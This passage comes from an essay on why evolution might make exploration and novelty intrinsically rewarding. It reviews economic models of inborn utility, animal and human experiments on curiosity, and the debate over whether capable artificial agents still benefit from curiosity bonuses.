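A costly search for a good reward makes most sense when many short-lived agents will use the result. Natural selection is a search of this kind. Singh and colleagues propose that animals are born finding exploration and play rewarding because ancestors with these rewards left more offspring. Their argument, with one step that economists have worked out in more detail, has four premises:

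1. Selection favours reward functions that lead animals to leave more offspring.
2. A reward function affects the number of offspring through what the animal learns to do during its life.
3. Births are too rare and come too late for an animal to learn from them.
4. Some activities, such as exploring and handling objects, are useful in most of the environments an animal might be born into.

If all four are true, selection should favour animals that find those activities rewarding in themselves.

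Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, show why births are a poor signal to learn from. Suppose option A leads to two offspring two-thirds of the time and one offspring otherwise, while option B leads to two offspring only a third of the time. An animal that doesn't know this tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, or picks at random if they tie. It commits to B a third of the time, a mistake that an animal born with a preference for A never makes. The animal born with the preference averages 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for the one that relied on its own trials. Even ten trials of each option would leave a 6% chance of choosing wrongly, and many animals never breed twenty times. Births also come late. Fitness plays out over longer than one life, as *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting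 for decisions under risk* points out, so animals need earlier signals to learn from.

This explains why animals find food rewarding, but not why they find exploring rewarding. An animal that eats several times a day gets plenty of feedback from its meals and might learn from it when exploring is worthwhile. Explaining curiosity therefore requires a further reason why food alone is not enough.

### What the simulations support

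The experiments with boxes, water and hidden worms give reasons why evolution would reward curiosity directly. In each experiment, the best reward favoured something besides eating. In the late-food condition, meals came too late to teach the agent about boxes. In the hidden-worm world, the agent's memory was too poor for a reward for eating to guide its search.

But in these experiments, the researchers assumed most of the premises and tested whether the conclusion follows from them. They chose the winning rewards by lifetime score instead of simulating selection, gave every agent a way to learn or plan from reward, and decided what the environments had in common. For example, food came from opening boxes in all six box worlds. Meals stood in for offspring, so the experiments don't show that births are too rare to learn from.

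Singh and colleagues say their results explain why evolution would make exploration, manipulation and play rewarding. The results support the weaker claim that evolution could have done so if ancestral environments were similar enough to those in the experiments. Only the hidden-worm experiment produced a reward for novelty.

Singh and colleagues also suggest why inborn rewards so often involve novelty or surprise. An animal's surroundings depend on where it is born, but its body and brain are much the same anywhere. A vole's memory of where it has recently been works the same way in every valley, so a reward based on this memory can be useful in all of them, unlike a reward for entering one particular thicket.

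### Food and play on the same scale

This account leads to the continuum Barto described, on which intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they serve reproduction. Sex is more closely linked to having descendants than childhood play is, but both only make descendants more likely. Singh and colleagues therefore say that, strictly speaking, every primary reward could count as intrinsic.

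Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards are hard to separate. In 2009, Singh and colleagues called the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Yet drinking and opening a box both matter only because they make a later meal possible. The same kind of search found both rewards, and they are not mathematically distinct. A psychologist might still want the distinction, since thirst signals a bodily need and an unopened box doesn't. But if the account is right, the evolutionary explanation for why animals like food should also work for curiosity, with a longer chain of causes between the activity and its benefit.

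### A model of why animals like eating

Economists independently reached a similar view. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked why people get *utility* (the quantity their choices maximise) from food and sex and not just from having descendants.

In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food it has found. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is p if it eats and q if it goes without. The animal gets an imperfect signal about each chance, and it uses the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate. Success is worth 1 to the animal and failure 0, and eating brings an extra utility of y whatever happens later. The animal eats if:

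y + estimate of p > estimate of q

If y is 0, the animal eats only in order to survive. If y is positive, it also likes eating for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of y that leads to success most often satisfies:

E[ p − q | the animal is undecided ] = 0

So when the animal is undecided, eating and going without should be equally good on average. If eating is better in those cases, an animal that liked eating slightly more would succeed more often. If the animal interprets its signals correctly, the best y is 0.

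In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal judges it perfectly. The chance of success without food is always one in three, but the animal's impression of that chance is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With no liking for food, the animal succeeds 50% of the time. The best y, 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. An animal that knew both chances would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the liking for food makes up for a little less than half of the loss from misjudging the chance of success without food.

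This animal makes one decision and already compares the final outcomes, so it would gain nothing by planning further ahead. But it doesn't know that its impressions of the danger of hunger are worthless. Samuelson and Swinkels find that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about descendants. Sorg similarly finds that unlimited agents gain nothing from a different reward, but the economists' model isolates a different limitation.

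The model also implies that utility should reflect how badly animals misjudge an activity, not how valuable the activity is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to like courtship. Similarly, a vole that correctly judged the consequences of exploring would not need a reward for exploring, however useful it was.

Samuelson and Swinkels also use the model to explain temptation. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well, but judge poorly whether it is safe to skip a meal. A strong liking for meat would send him on hunts he rightly thinks too dangerous, while a weak one would let him pass up meat in front of him. The solution is a moderate liking for meat and some displeasure at leaving visible meat uneaten. In one example, the best push towards accepting an option is 1/8 when it is out of sight and 3/8 when it is visible, so passing up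 the visible option carries a penalty of 1/4. Curiosity might work similarly, making a closed box in front of an animal harder to ignore than one it remembers. This would fit Berlyne's description of curiosity as a kind of discomfort.

### Why a liking instead of a belief?

Robson and Robalino argue that local conditions change too quickly for evolution to fix behaviour directly instead of giving animals likings. An individual can learn where food is this year, but a species cannot adapt to that by natural selection. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, similarly argues that a suitable utility function lets individuals adapt quickly to odds they did not know in advance. Inborn likings can make up for what individuals have no time to learn, such as the long-term benefits of a varied diet.

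Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out how the two kinds of information should combine. Suppose a vole has to decide how many hours a day to spend exploring. Its own observations suggest 1 hour, while the experience of its ancestors, which it cannot consult, suggests 4. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 3.25 hours. In one of Rayo and Robson's examples, fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal choice. An animal then makes the best choice if its utility is:

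U = fitness − λ/(1 − λ) · (x − s)²

Here x is the vole's choice, s is the choice that ancestral evidence suggests, and λ is the ancestral share of the total precision, in this case ¾. The vole chooses 3.25 hours even though it knows only its own evidence. If its own evidence were as precise as its ancestors', λ would be ½ and it would explore for 2.5 hours. Inborn preferences should therefore be strongest where individuals are least able to judge for themselves. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers pose the greater total danger. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a bear but often have one to cross a river, so they have to judge rivers case by case.

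In this model, an animal born with the ancestral knowledge would do just as well without the extra term. Rayo and Robson consider such inborn knowledge unrealistic, and suggest that the use of likings may be an accident of evolutionary history. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that likings are easier to evolve. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection can preserve the change however complicated the link between carrots and health. Evolving a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require far more trial and error.

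A preference for exploring might be in the reward partly because a fixed reward doesn't wear off. A high starting estimate of what unfamiliar places lead to would be just as easy to inherit, but experience could lower it too soon. Suppose one in fifty of a vole's exploratory trips finds something valuable enough to justify all the others. About two-thirds of voles would find nothing in their first 20 trips, and many might wrongly learn that exploring is useless.

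Samuelson and Swinkels use similar reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. In their example, each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest sick. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. Someone who wrongly believes the mushroom is safe will probably get sick once and stop eating it, so an inborn fear of snakes is more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms. A reward for exploring should therefore come with inborn fears of dangers that kill without warning.

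Even an animal that understands the odds may need a reward that differs from fitness. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) assume that happiness has upper and lower limits and that an animal cannot detect small differences in expected happiness. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the animal cannot detect a difference of less than 0.05. If happiness rises evenly with harvests from 0 to 100 berries, a place that yields 20 berries on average and one that yields 24 differ by only 0.04, so the animal confuses them. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 22 berries, and harvests have a standard deviation of 4, expected happiness is 0.31 at the first place and 0.69 at the second, which the animal can tell apart. Rayo and Becker show that a single jump is the best design, and that its position should move as the animal's prospects change. The result resembles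 the aspiration levels that helped Dubey and colleagues' agents, but here the limitation is coarse perception, not poor planning or slow learning.

### Is evolution an optimiser?

These accounts describe which rewards serve fitness well and leave out the details of mutation and inheritance. Burnham and Phelan (2023) state the underlying assumption strongly in *Biological welfare economics*, claiming that natural selection shaped all human emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that maximise relative reproductive success.

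Evolution may not have found the best possible reward. Selection usually works through small changes, so it may settle on a reward that no small change would improve, even if a very different one would be better. Rayo and Becker acknowledge this problem, but their model has only one such reward, which is also the best. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar assumption. Singh and colleagues' argument requires only that some rewards have an advantage over others, not that evolution found the best one.

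Selection may also never reach a stable outcome. In *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, Teichmann, Alonso and Broom note that when predators and prey evolve together, their populations may cycle or species may die out. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid such complications by assuming that one animal's success doesn't depend on how others behave. That assumption is doubtful for exploration. If a vole can follow others to the food they discover, it has less need to explore, so curious and incurious voles might persist side by side.

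Evolution may also produce exploration without rewarding it. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson's account of inborn utility functions for neglecting other ideas about evolved minds, such as specialised modules and simple rules of thumb. A vole might have a rule to inspect anything unfamiliar. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, accept that reward functions do not account for instinctive behaviour. But a fixed rule would not explain why monkeys learn new tasks for the chance to handle objects, because that learning requires the handling to act as a reward.

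The optimising approach can also explain too much. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, and almost any reward function is probably optimal in some ancestral environment. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an animal judges both options correctly on average, but selection still favours a dislike of accepting because the animal overrates the option in close cases. A theorist who hasn't measured how animals err in close cases could therefore use the model to explain either why animals like exploring or why they dislike it.

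### Five possible origins

Terminal curiosity might have any of at least five origins, or a mixture of them.

| Origin | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Limited planning | Curiosity helps most when the benefits of information lie just beyond the animal's planning depth. It stops helping animals that can plan far enough. |
| Short learning time | Curiosity is strongest in animals that live long enough to use what they learn, but not long enough to learn it efficiently without help. |
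| Inherited knowledge | Curiosity favours the kinds of information that were useful to ancestors. It still helps animals that plan well but have poor information, and it misfires when the environment changes. |
| Learned association | Newborns lack curiosity. It grows when exploring leads to food or safety, and fades when it stops doing so. |
| By-product of another trait | Curiosity varies with that trait, not with the usefulness of information. Losing it alone would cost few offspring. |

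Berlyne's evidence that infant monkeys handle objects within days of birth counts against learned association as a general explanation of curiosity, although learned association may still explain an adult's particular interests.

The by-product explanation is harder to rule out. Dubey and colleagues' agents looked curious even though their reward included only food and a constant. Curiosity in animals might similarly be a side effect of dissatisfaction or of a general drive for stimulation. Evidence that curiosity is useful today would not rule this out, because selection can preserve a side effect that turns out to help.

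Sorg's agents did better not to learn to fish if they would die before they could benefit from it. So shorter-lived animals should not necessarily be more curious just because they have less time to learn. Instead, we should expect curiosity to peak at intermediate lifespans, relative to how much there is to learn.

A reward that makes up for limited planning is especially easy to confuse with one that supplies inherited knowledge, because the same reward can do either. In the earlier example of the gap in the wall, looking was worth 56 and staying at the bramble 50, but a vole that planned with frozen beliefs estimated the value of looking as only 47 and stayed. Suppose a second vole plans perfectly but believes the chance of finding berries beyond the gap is 5%, when it is really 20%. Its estimate for looking is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 45 = 47.75, so it stays too. A one-off reward of 4 for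 entering a new place would send both voles through the gap.

An observer could tell the two voles apart by improving their planning or their information. Without the reward, better planning would send only the first vole through the gap, and accurate information about the odds would send only the second.

This test works only on voles without the inborn reward. A vole born with the reward may keep enjoying new places even when it plans well enough not to need the help, much as people enjoy sex when they use contraception. An unusually good planner could therefore be as curious as the rest of its species even if curiosity evolved to make up for limited planning. The planning explanation makes a clearer prediction about populations that have differed in planning ability for many generations, because selection would have had time to adjust their rewards.

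## Does evidence from people and animals fit limited planning?

Comparing populations that have differed in planning ability for many generations would take a very long time, so psychologists have instead studied individual people, monkeys and rats. If curiosity makes up for limited planning, animals should sometimes want information that is useless to them, because working out which information is useful would require the calculation that curiosity is meant to replace. The simplest version of the account also predicts that people will rely more on novelty when planning becomes harder.

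### Information that changes nothing

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two macaque monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later, the monkey received either a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever colour it chose. One colour brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other brought up a meaningless symbol. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other chose it almost always.

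The information did not bring the monkeys more water, but it might have made the water more pleasant by letting them prepare their mouths for it. The researchers therefore ran a version in which a later symbol always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived. The monkeys now chose only between learning the size at once and learning it a little later. Both preferred to learn at once, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both switched their choice of colour.

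The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that they identified as probably releasing dopamine. Such neurons fire more when events turn out better than the animal expected, so their activity resembles the bracketed correction in Q-learning. The neurons that responded to news of a large drink also fired more for the informative target than for the uninformative one. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger in sessions where the animal chose information more often. Water and information about water therefore seem to affect the same reward signal.

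These monkeys did not have to give up any water for the information, so their choices show what they preferred but not how much water they would have traded for it. A perfect planner that cared only about water would have had no preference. Shallow planning within the task is an unlikely cause, because the choice led only to a symbol and then a drink, and the monkeys had many sessions to learn this. The preference more likely comes from what they find rewarding. The experiment is therefore good evidence for terminal curiosity, at least about water, but it doesn't show where that curiosity came from.

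The preference might even come from secondary reward. Suppose the symbol for a large drink is worth 3 to the monkey, because it predicts water, and the symbol for a small drink is worth −1. The informative target is then worth 1 on average, while the meaningless symbols are worth 0. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their results fit this explanation. The results also fit the view of some economists that people prefer to resolve uncertainty early, either for its own sake or because of feelings such as hope and anxiety. Economists have often found this preference in people, and psychologists have found related behaviour in rats and pigeons.

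*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops another alternative, in which animals enjoy looking forward to a reward and a pleasant surprise strengthens that enjoyment. In one experiment, macaques preferred a target that always led to information over one that did so half the time, and they liked a target that never did least. The model reproduces this order, but so does a plain reward for information.

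A better test is whether animals seek information when the news is likely to be bad. An animal that finds all information rewarding should still want to know, whereas one that enjoys anticipation might prefer not to. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites many cases in which people or animals avoid uncertain options because they might reveal something unpleasant. This is evidence against the idea that a reward for information is the only motive, although an animal could have such a reward and also dislike bad news.

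### How many choices are left

Information is worth more to someone who has longer to use it. The psychologist Robert Wilson and his colleagues used the *horizon task*, introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), to test whether people take this into account. Participants play two slot machines whose average payoffs they don't know. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, for example three on one machine and one on the other. Participants then have either one free choice or six. Payoffs vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points (*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*), so a single play leaves a good deal of uncertainty about that average.

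A player with one choice left can't use anything it reveals, but a player with six can use what the first reveals to improve the other five. People choose the lesser-known machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, which psychologists call *directed exploration*. When they have seen both machines equally often, they are also more likely to choose the one that has paid less if they have six choices left, which is *random exploration*. Wilson and his colleagues concluded that people can control both tendencies and use them to explore.

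This is good evidence that people have instrumental curiosity. But the task reveals little about terminal curiosity, because it measures the difference in behavior between long and short games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* presents this as an advantage, since it controls for how much each person likes or dislikes ambiguity. Someone who enjoys trying unknown machines would try them in games of both lengths, so taking the difference would remove most of this effect.

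In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues adapted the task for rats. Two feeders each gave a fixed number of drops of sugar water, from 0 to 5, throughout a game. In most versions, a blinking light guided the rat to one feeder, and the rat then chose freely between that feeder and the unknown one. The rat could learn the unknown feeder's value in a single visit.

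Suppose the known feeder gives 3 drops and the unknown one gives 2.5 on average. A rat with one choice left should stay with the known feeder. With six choices left, it should try the unknown feeder and then use the better of the two, which gives 3.5 drops on average. This plan gives an average total of 2.5 + 5 × 3.5 = 20 drops, compared with 18 for staying. If the known feeder gives 4 drops, exploring is not worthwhile with six choices left but is just worthwhile with fifteen. If it gives 5, exploring is never worthwhile.

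Forty students who played a similar game on a computer chose the unknown option more often when more choices remained, but the rats did so less often. In the version with the best controls, four rats played 5,587 games, with short and long games in the same session, and tried the unknown feeder less often when they had six choices left than when they had one. The researchers suspected that frequent short games made the surroundings seem changeable, which might encourage exploring. Random rewards did make the rats explore more, but they also made the rats' choices noisier, which the length of the game had not done. The researchers concluded that changeability alone could not explain the result.

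The rats did respond to how good the known feeder was. The six rats in one experiment tried the unknown feeder 95% of the time when the known one gave nothing, and 27.5% of the time when it gave the maximum of 5 drops. A constant reward for trying something unknown could explain why they wasted visits on the unknown feeder when the known one gave the maximum. Error could also explain it, since the rats chose the better feeder only 83% of the time even at the end of the longest games. A constant reward also predicts equal exploration in short and long games, but the rats explored less in long ones. Their behaviour therefore doesn't fit good planning or a constant reward that replaces it, though the samples are too small to support conclusions about animals in general.

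*A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) starts from the purpose of curiosity and proposes that people seek whatever will most improve their ability to respond well in future. Depending on the environment, this means either completely new things or things of intermediate complexity. Suppose a vole learns half as much from each look at a kind of berry as from the look before. If it will encounter every kind equally often, it should inspect one it has never seen. If it will mostly encounter kinds that are already common, a new kind may never matter and it has little left to learn from a very familiar one, so it should inspect a moderately familiar kind.

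The analysis doesn't assume a particular mechanism. People who match its predictions might be calculating the benefit of what they learn, or they might simply prefer the kinds of things that tend to bring that benefit. The analysis can therefore help predict which simple preference would serve an animal in a given environment, but behavior that matches its predictions doesn't show that limited planning made the preference necessary.

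### Exploring where there is nothing to find

Researchers can distinguish a liking for novelty from a calculation of its benefits if new things keep appearing but are useless. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a maze of 61 images. Each image had three discs below it, and clicking a disc led to another image. A path of six images led to a goal worth money. At the fourth image, one disc led off the path into a set of 50 images. For each image in this set, two discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.

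The experimenters told players that the maze had three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and asked them to reach a goal five times. But every player reached the same goal each time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. This goal was worth 2 francs for some players, 3 for others and 4 for the rest. After the first round, players who had found 2 francs had good reason to look for a better goal, while players who had found 4 had none.

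Among the 57 players in the analysis, those with the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the most time in the random part. They searched just as long in the last round as in the second, although by then they could in principle have worked out how that part worked. Those with the 4-franc goal explored least, but some still wandered among the random images. Most players knew the way to the goal. In maps drawn afterwards, at least 75% of players got each link on the main path right, and 30 of the 57 drew the entire path.

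The researchers then fitted four learning models to the players' clicks. All four combined planning with learned habits and included a reward for money. Three also included a reward for novelty (rarely seen images), information gain or surprise. The fourth had no such extra reward and explored only because its starting estimates were optimistic. The novelty model described most players best, and the information-gain model came second. In the last round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of clicks, compared with a third for guessing.

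In this experiment, a reward for novelty explained the players' behaviour better than optimism, which can also look like curiosity. A reward for information gain should lose its effect once a player understands the random part, yet the players' interest did not fade. How much they explored depended on whether a better goal might exist, as a sensible calculation would require, but novelty better explained where they explored. People may therefore plan how much to search and use a liking for novelty to decide where.

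The evidence for waste has limits. Players lost only time by making extra clicks, and the researchers accept that the 2-franc players were right to keep searching. They also excluded four people who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. Three had the 4-franc goal, and they may have been the most curious players rather than the least attentive. The researchers describe their models, which have about 30 adjustable numbers, as summaries of the data that may not match how people think.

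Even if people do find novelty rewarding, limited planning need not be the cause. They could have inherited the knowledge that unfamiliar places are usually worth visiting, or they could simply enjoy the stimulation of new pictures. In a further experiment, researchers could tell some of the players that the random images contain no goals. If these players stopped visiting the images, the others had probably overestimated their chances of finding a goal there. Any who kept visiting would be doing so because they liked it.

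People also do not seek the same thing in every task. *Novelty is not surprise* describes a related experiment in which players had to find a hidden reward. Novelty again explained their behaviour better than surprise, uncertainty or optimism. Novelty drew people toward places they had seldom seen, even when they knew exactly what the next step would bring. Seeking novelty is a natural way to look for something hidden, but the paper suggests that uncertainty might be a better guide for drawing an accurate map.

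The 194-person study of how people balance approaching and avoiding uncertainty supports that suggestion. Participants had to learn which of two decks on each of four tables contained more cards of a given colour. They earned nothing while exploring, then received 25 cents for each correct answer in a final test. Their uncertainty about a table predicted their choices better than the number of cards they had seen there. They tended to choose tables where they had already seen more cards, the opposite of what a count-based novelty bonus predicts, because they kept returning to the tables that were hard to learn.

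Learning progress also affects what people explore. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people move freely between environments that each produced a noisy but learnable sequence of events. People stayed longer where they were learning faster, much as Schmidhuber's 1991 agent would have done. When they moved on, both novelty and expected progress affected where they went. A single inborn bonus for novelty is therefore too simple to explain human curiosity. People may have several such rewards, or their goals may determine what they find interesting.

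### When thinking gets harder

An experimenter can make thinking harder by giving people something else to remember. Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2019), in *Should we control?*, had 25 students play games with three decks of cards that gave different numbers of points. The computer chose the first six draws, and in half the games it left one deck untouched. Before the free choices began, the students saw nine digits, either in numerical order, which was easy, or shuffled, which was hard. After each choice, they named the digit that came after a given one. The table shows the students' first free choices in the games with an untouched deck.

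| Deck | Digits in order | Digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 47% | 34% |
| Best-paying so far | 40% | 46% |
| The other familiar deck | 13% | 20% |

Directed exploration fell and random exploration rose. With the shuffled digits, the students chose the untouched deck about as often as if they had picked at random. In the researchers' model, the change comes from a smaller weight on information rather than a general increase in randomness.

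Brown, Hallquist and colleagues (2022), in *Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints*, made the game itself more demanding. They had 95 students choose among four or eight segments of a wheel, each with a fixed chance of paying out, while the screen either displayed or hid past results. With four segments and visible results, the students' choices implied an exploration bonus of about 2.5 on the researchers' scale. Having eight segments lowered the bonus by about 3.9. Hiding the results lowered it by about 2.8, although the evidence for that change was weaker. The bonus was therefore close to zero or negative in either harder condition.

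In the easiest condition, the students still explored more than the simulated player that earned the most, which looks like curiosity beyond what the task rewards. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much of their exploration was excessive, because the simulated player was a noisy learner whose bonus weight stayed fixed for all 30 free choices, while a perfect planner could explore early and stop later.

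Time pressure had a similar effect in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 99 people recruited online chose repeatedly among four options, with either no time limit or 400 milliseconds per choice. Under pressure, people were less drawn to options they were uncertain about, and their odds of repeating the previous choice were about 40% higher. Without the limit, they took longer over uncertain options, which suggests that considering uncertainty takes effort.

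Earlier results are less consistent. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people and monkeys under time pressure became more eager to choose uncertain options, and others in which mental load made people less likely to choose the option with the highest expected value. Some of the disagreement comes from counting any departure from the best-looking option as exploration, because a tired or hurried person can explore more at random while doing less directed exploration. But this does not explain the greater eagerness for uncertain options, so the fall in directed exploration may depend on the task.

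People also sometimes avoid uncertainty without outside pressure. In the experiment with four tables, participants usually chose the table they were less sure about. But on about 22% of trials, they knew so little about both tables on offer that they preferred the more familiar one. These choices were faster and did not impair learning. Nobody could earn money during this phase, so participants were not giving up information for reward. The researchers suggest that participants were saving mental effort.

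### Does this refute the account?

The simplest version of the account predicts that people will rely more on novelty when thinking is harder, but in these three experiments with cognitive load, memory demands and time pressure, they became less inclined to choose unfamiliar or uncertain options. This could mean that curiosity doesn't make up for limited planning, or that much of the exploration in these tasks itself depends on planning.

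*Deep exploration as a unifying account of explore-exploit behavior* (Wilson, Wang and colleagues, 2020) develops the second possibility with a model in which a person decides by imagining a small number of possible futures, each extending far ahead. The vole at the gap in the wall shows how this can produce exploration without any reward for novelty. As before, the vole believes that going through the gap has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and an 80% chance of being worth 45, while staying at the bramble is worth 50.

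If the vole imagines only one future, it pictures berries one time in five and goes through the gap only then. If it imagines ten and averages them, a single future with berries is enough to raise the average to 50.5, so it goes 89% of the time. If it imagines a hundred, it almost always goes. With more planning, the vole's decision to explore depends less on chance. Wilson, Wang and colleagues found a matching pattern in people playing a simple game of this kind. People who responded more slowly showed more directed and less random exploration, and the same was true of each person's slower choices compared with their faster ones.

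Two other findings fit this interpretation. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of this region, at the front of the brain, affected directed but not random exploration in the horizon task. Researchers have linked the region to deliberate control of behaviour. The study of temporal discounting found that directed but not random exploration is related to how people discount later rewards. The value of information depends on the same kind of discounting, as the vole's choice showed.

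The account could therefore still be correct if it applies only to terminal curiosity. Evolution would have set an inborn reward for novelty to suit people's usual abilities, so having to remember nine digits would not strengthen it. Mental load would reduce instrumental exploration but not the liking for novelty. Some preference for unfamiliar options should then remain under load, but there was hardly any in the card game, and the estimated bonus disappeared in the wheel game. These results suggest that a reward for novelty contributes little to such gambling tasks, or that load disrupts it too.

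Disruption is plausible because a novelty bonus requires memory, as it did for Sorg's agents. A student can't favour the untouched deck without remembering which one it is. None of these experiments measured planning depth. Time pressure seems to make people look fewer steps ahead in planning tasks, but the card game requires little looking ahead and a lot of memory. The experiments therefore test whether exploring takes mental effort better than they test whether curiosity makes up for limited planning.

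The maze of images would allow a better test, because people can probably recognise an unfamiliar picture with little effort. Researchers could ask players to remember digits while exploring the maze. If novelty-seeking is a low-effort substitute for planning, players should still be drawn to unfamiliar images, but how much they explore should depend less on whether a better goal might exist. If the attraction to unfamiliar images also weakened, it would look more like another product of effortful thought.

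Comparing age groups is a poor test of the simple account. Children appear to explore more than adults in some situations, which would fit the account if children plan less well. But children also know less and have longer to use what they learn, so exploring is worth more to them however well they plan. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports that older adults do less random exploration in the horizon task. Mental load increased random exploration among the students in the card game, so ageing does not simply act like a heavier load.

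## Does the benefit disappear as agents become more capable?

Psychologists can hurry people or burden their memory, but they can't make anyone plan twenty steps further ahead. Engineers can do this to an artificial agent. Since an unlimited agent gains nothing from an internal reward that differs from the designer's, one might expect curiosity to disappear from artificial agents as they improve. That expectation combines three separate claims:

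- The gain from the best internal reward shrinks as agents become more capable.
- Designers of capable agents will stop adding curiosity.
- An agent that is already curious will lose its curiosity once it is capable enough.

Sorg and colleagues claimed only that a different reward has less opportunity to help as designers become able to build a wider range of agents. The theorem compares the best agents a designer could build. It doesn't predict what designers will do, or what will happen to a curious agent that gets a better planner.

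### Does the gain shrink?

By the theorem, a better reward can't recover more than the agent loses through its limitations. In the row of five cells, agents with the plain food reward and planning depths of 0 to 4 take 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0 steps more than necessary, so the most a better reward could save falls as planning improves. The bonus for new cells saves nothing at a depth of 0, because an agent that can't use a reward gains nothing from a better one. It saves the most at a depth of 1, so the actual gain rises before it falls.

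The gain in the corridor experiment also peaked at middle depths. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limitation, with little gain for agents that are almost unlimited or almost helpless. Whether more ability raises or lowers the gain therefore depends on how capable the agent already is. Easing one limitation can also make a reward more useful against another. For example, the Acrobot agent needed more than two bins before it could use a reward for height.

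How capable an agent must be before the benefit disappears also depends on the task. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, the best policy that fits a larger computing budget beats every policy that fits a smaller one by an arbitrarily large margin. The theorem shows only that such tasks exist, not that a different reward would help the weaker agent. But it means that an agent with nothing left to gain from a different reward on its current tasks may still be badly limited on harder ones.

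### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, who designed the maze agents, and his former student Khurram Javed doubt that any agent will outgrow its limits. After a talk by Javed, the Alberta AI institute Amii (2023) summarised their *big world hypothesis* as the view that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls this obvious because the world contains many other agents. If those agents also improve, extra computing power won't let any one of them model all the rest. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Javed and Sutton expect the hypothesis to hold even as computing power grows exponentially.

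The same work describes a rival view, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. If the hypothesis is right, an agent trained on enough of the world might learn the process that generates it, and could then handle new tasks without learning anything more.

Sutton concludes that an agent in a big world has to rely on rough approximations, so it should keep learning and adjust them to whichever part of the world it is in. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns this into two requirements for an artificial test world: extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

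Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. In their formal model, the world is a computation that can run any program, and the agent is a program running in one part of it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. However large a designer makes the agent, it is always smaller than the grid that contains it.

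They then define a goal for the agent, *interactivity*, which is high when the agent's behaviour keeps getting more complex but remains predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops. They prove that, by this measure, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. However, the measure rewards learning, much as the reward for Schmidhuber's 1991 agent did. A vole judged by the berries it eats might do best to find a good bramble and learn nothing more, so the proof doesn't show that a designer who wants berries needs an agent that learns for ever.

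If the hypothesis is right, every agent outside a toy world is limited, and a different reward might always help. But the best reward might not favour novelty. In the Dark Room world, the best reward kept the agent away from a place it could not predict, and a big world contains many such places. A big world also never runs out of new things, so an agent with a bonus for novelty would always have somewhere else to go instead of doing its task.

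### Exploration bonuses in Atari games

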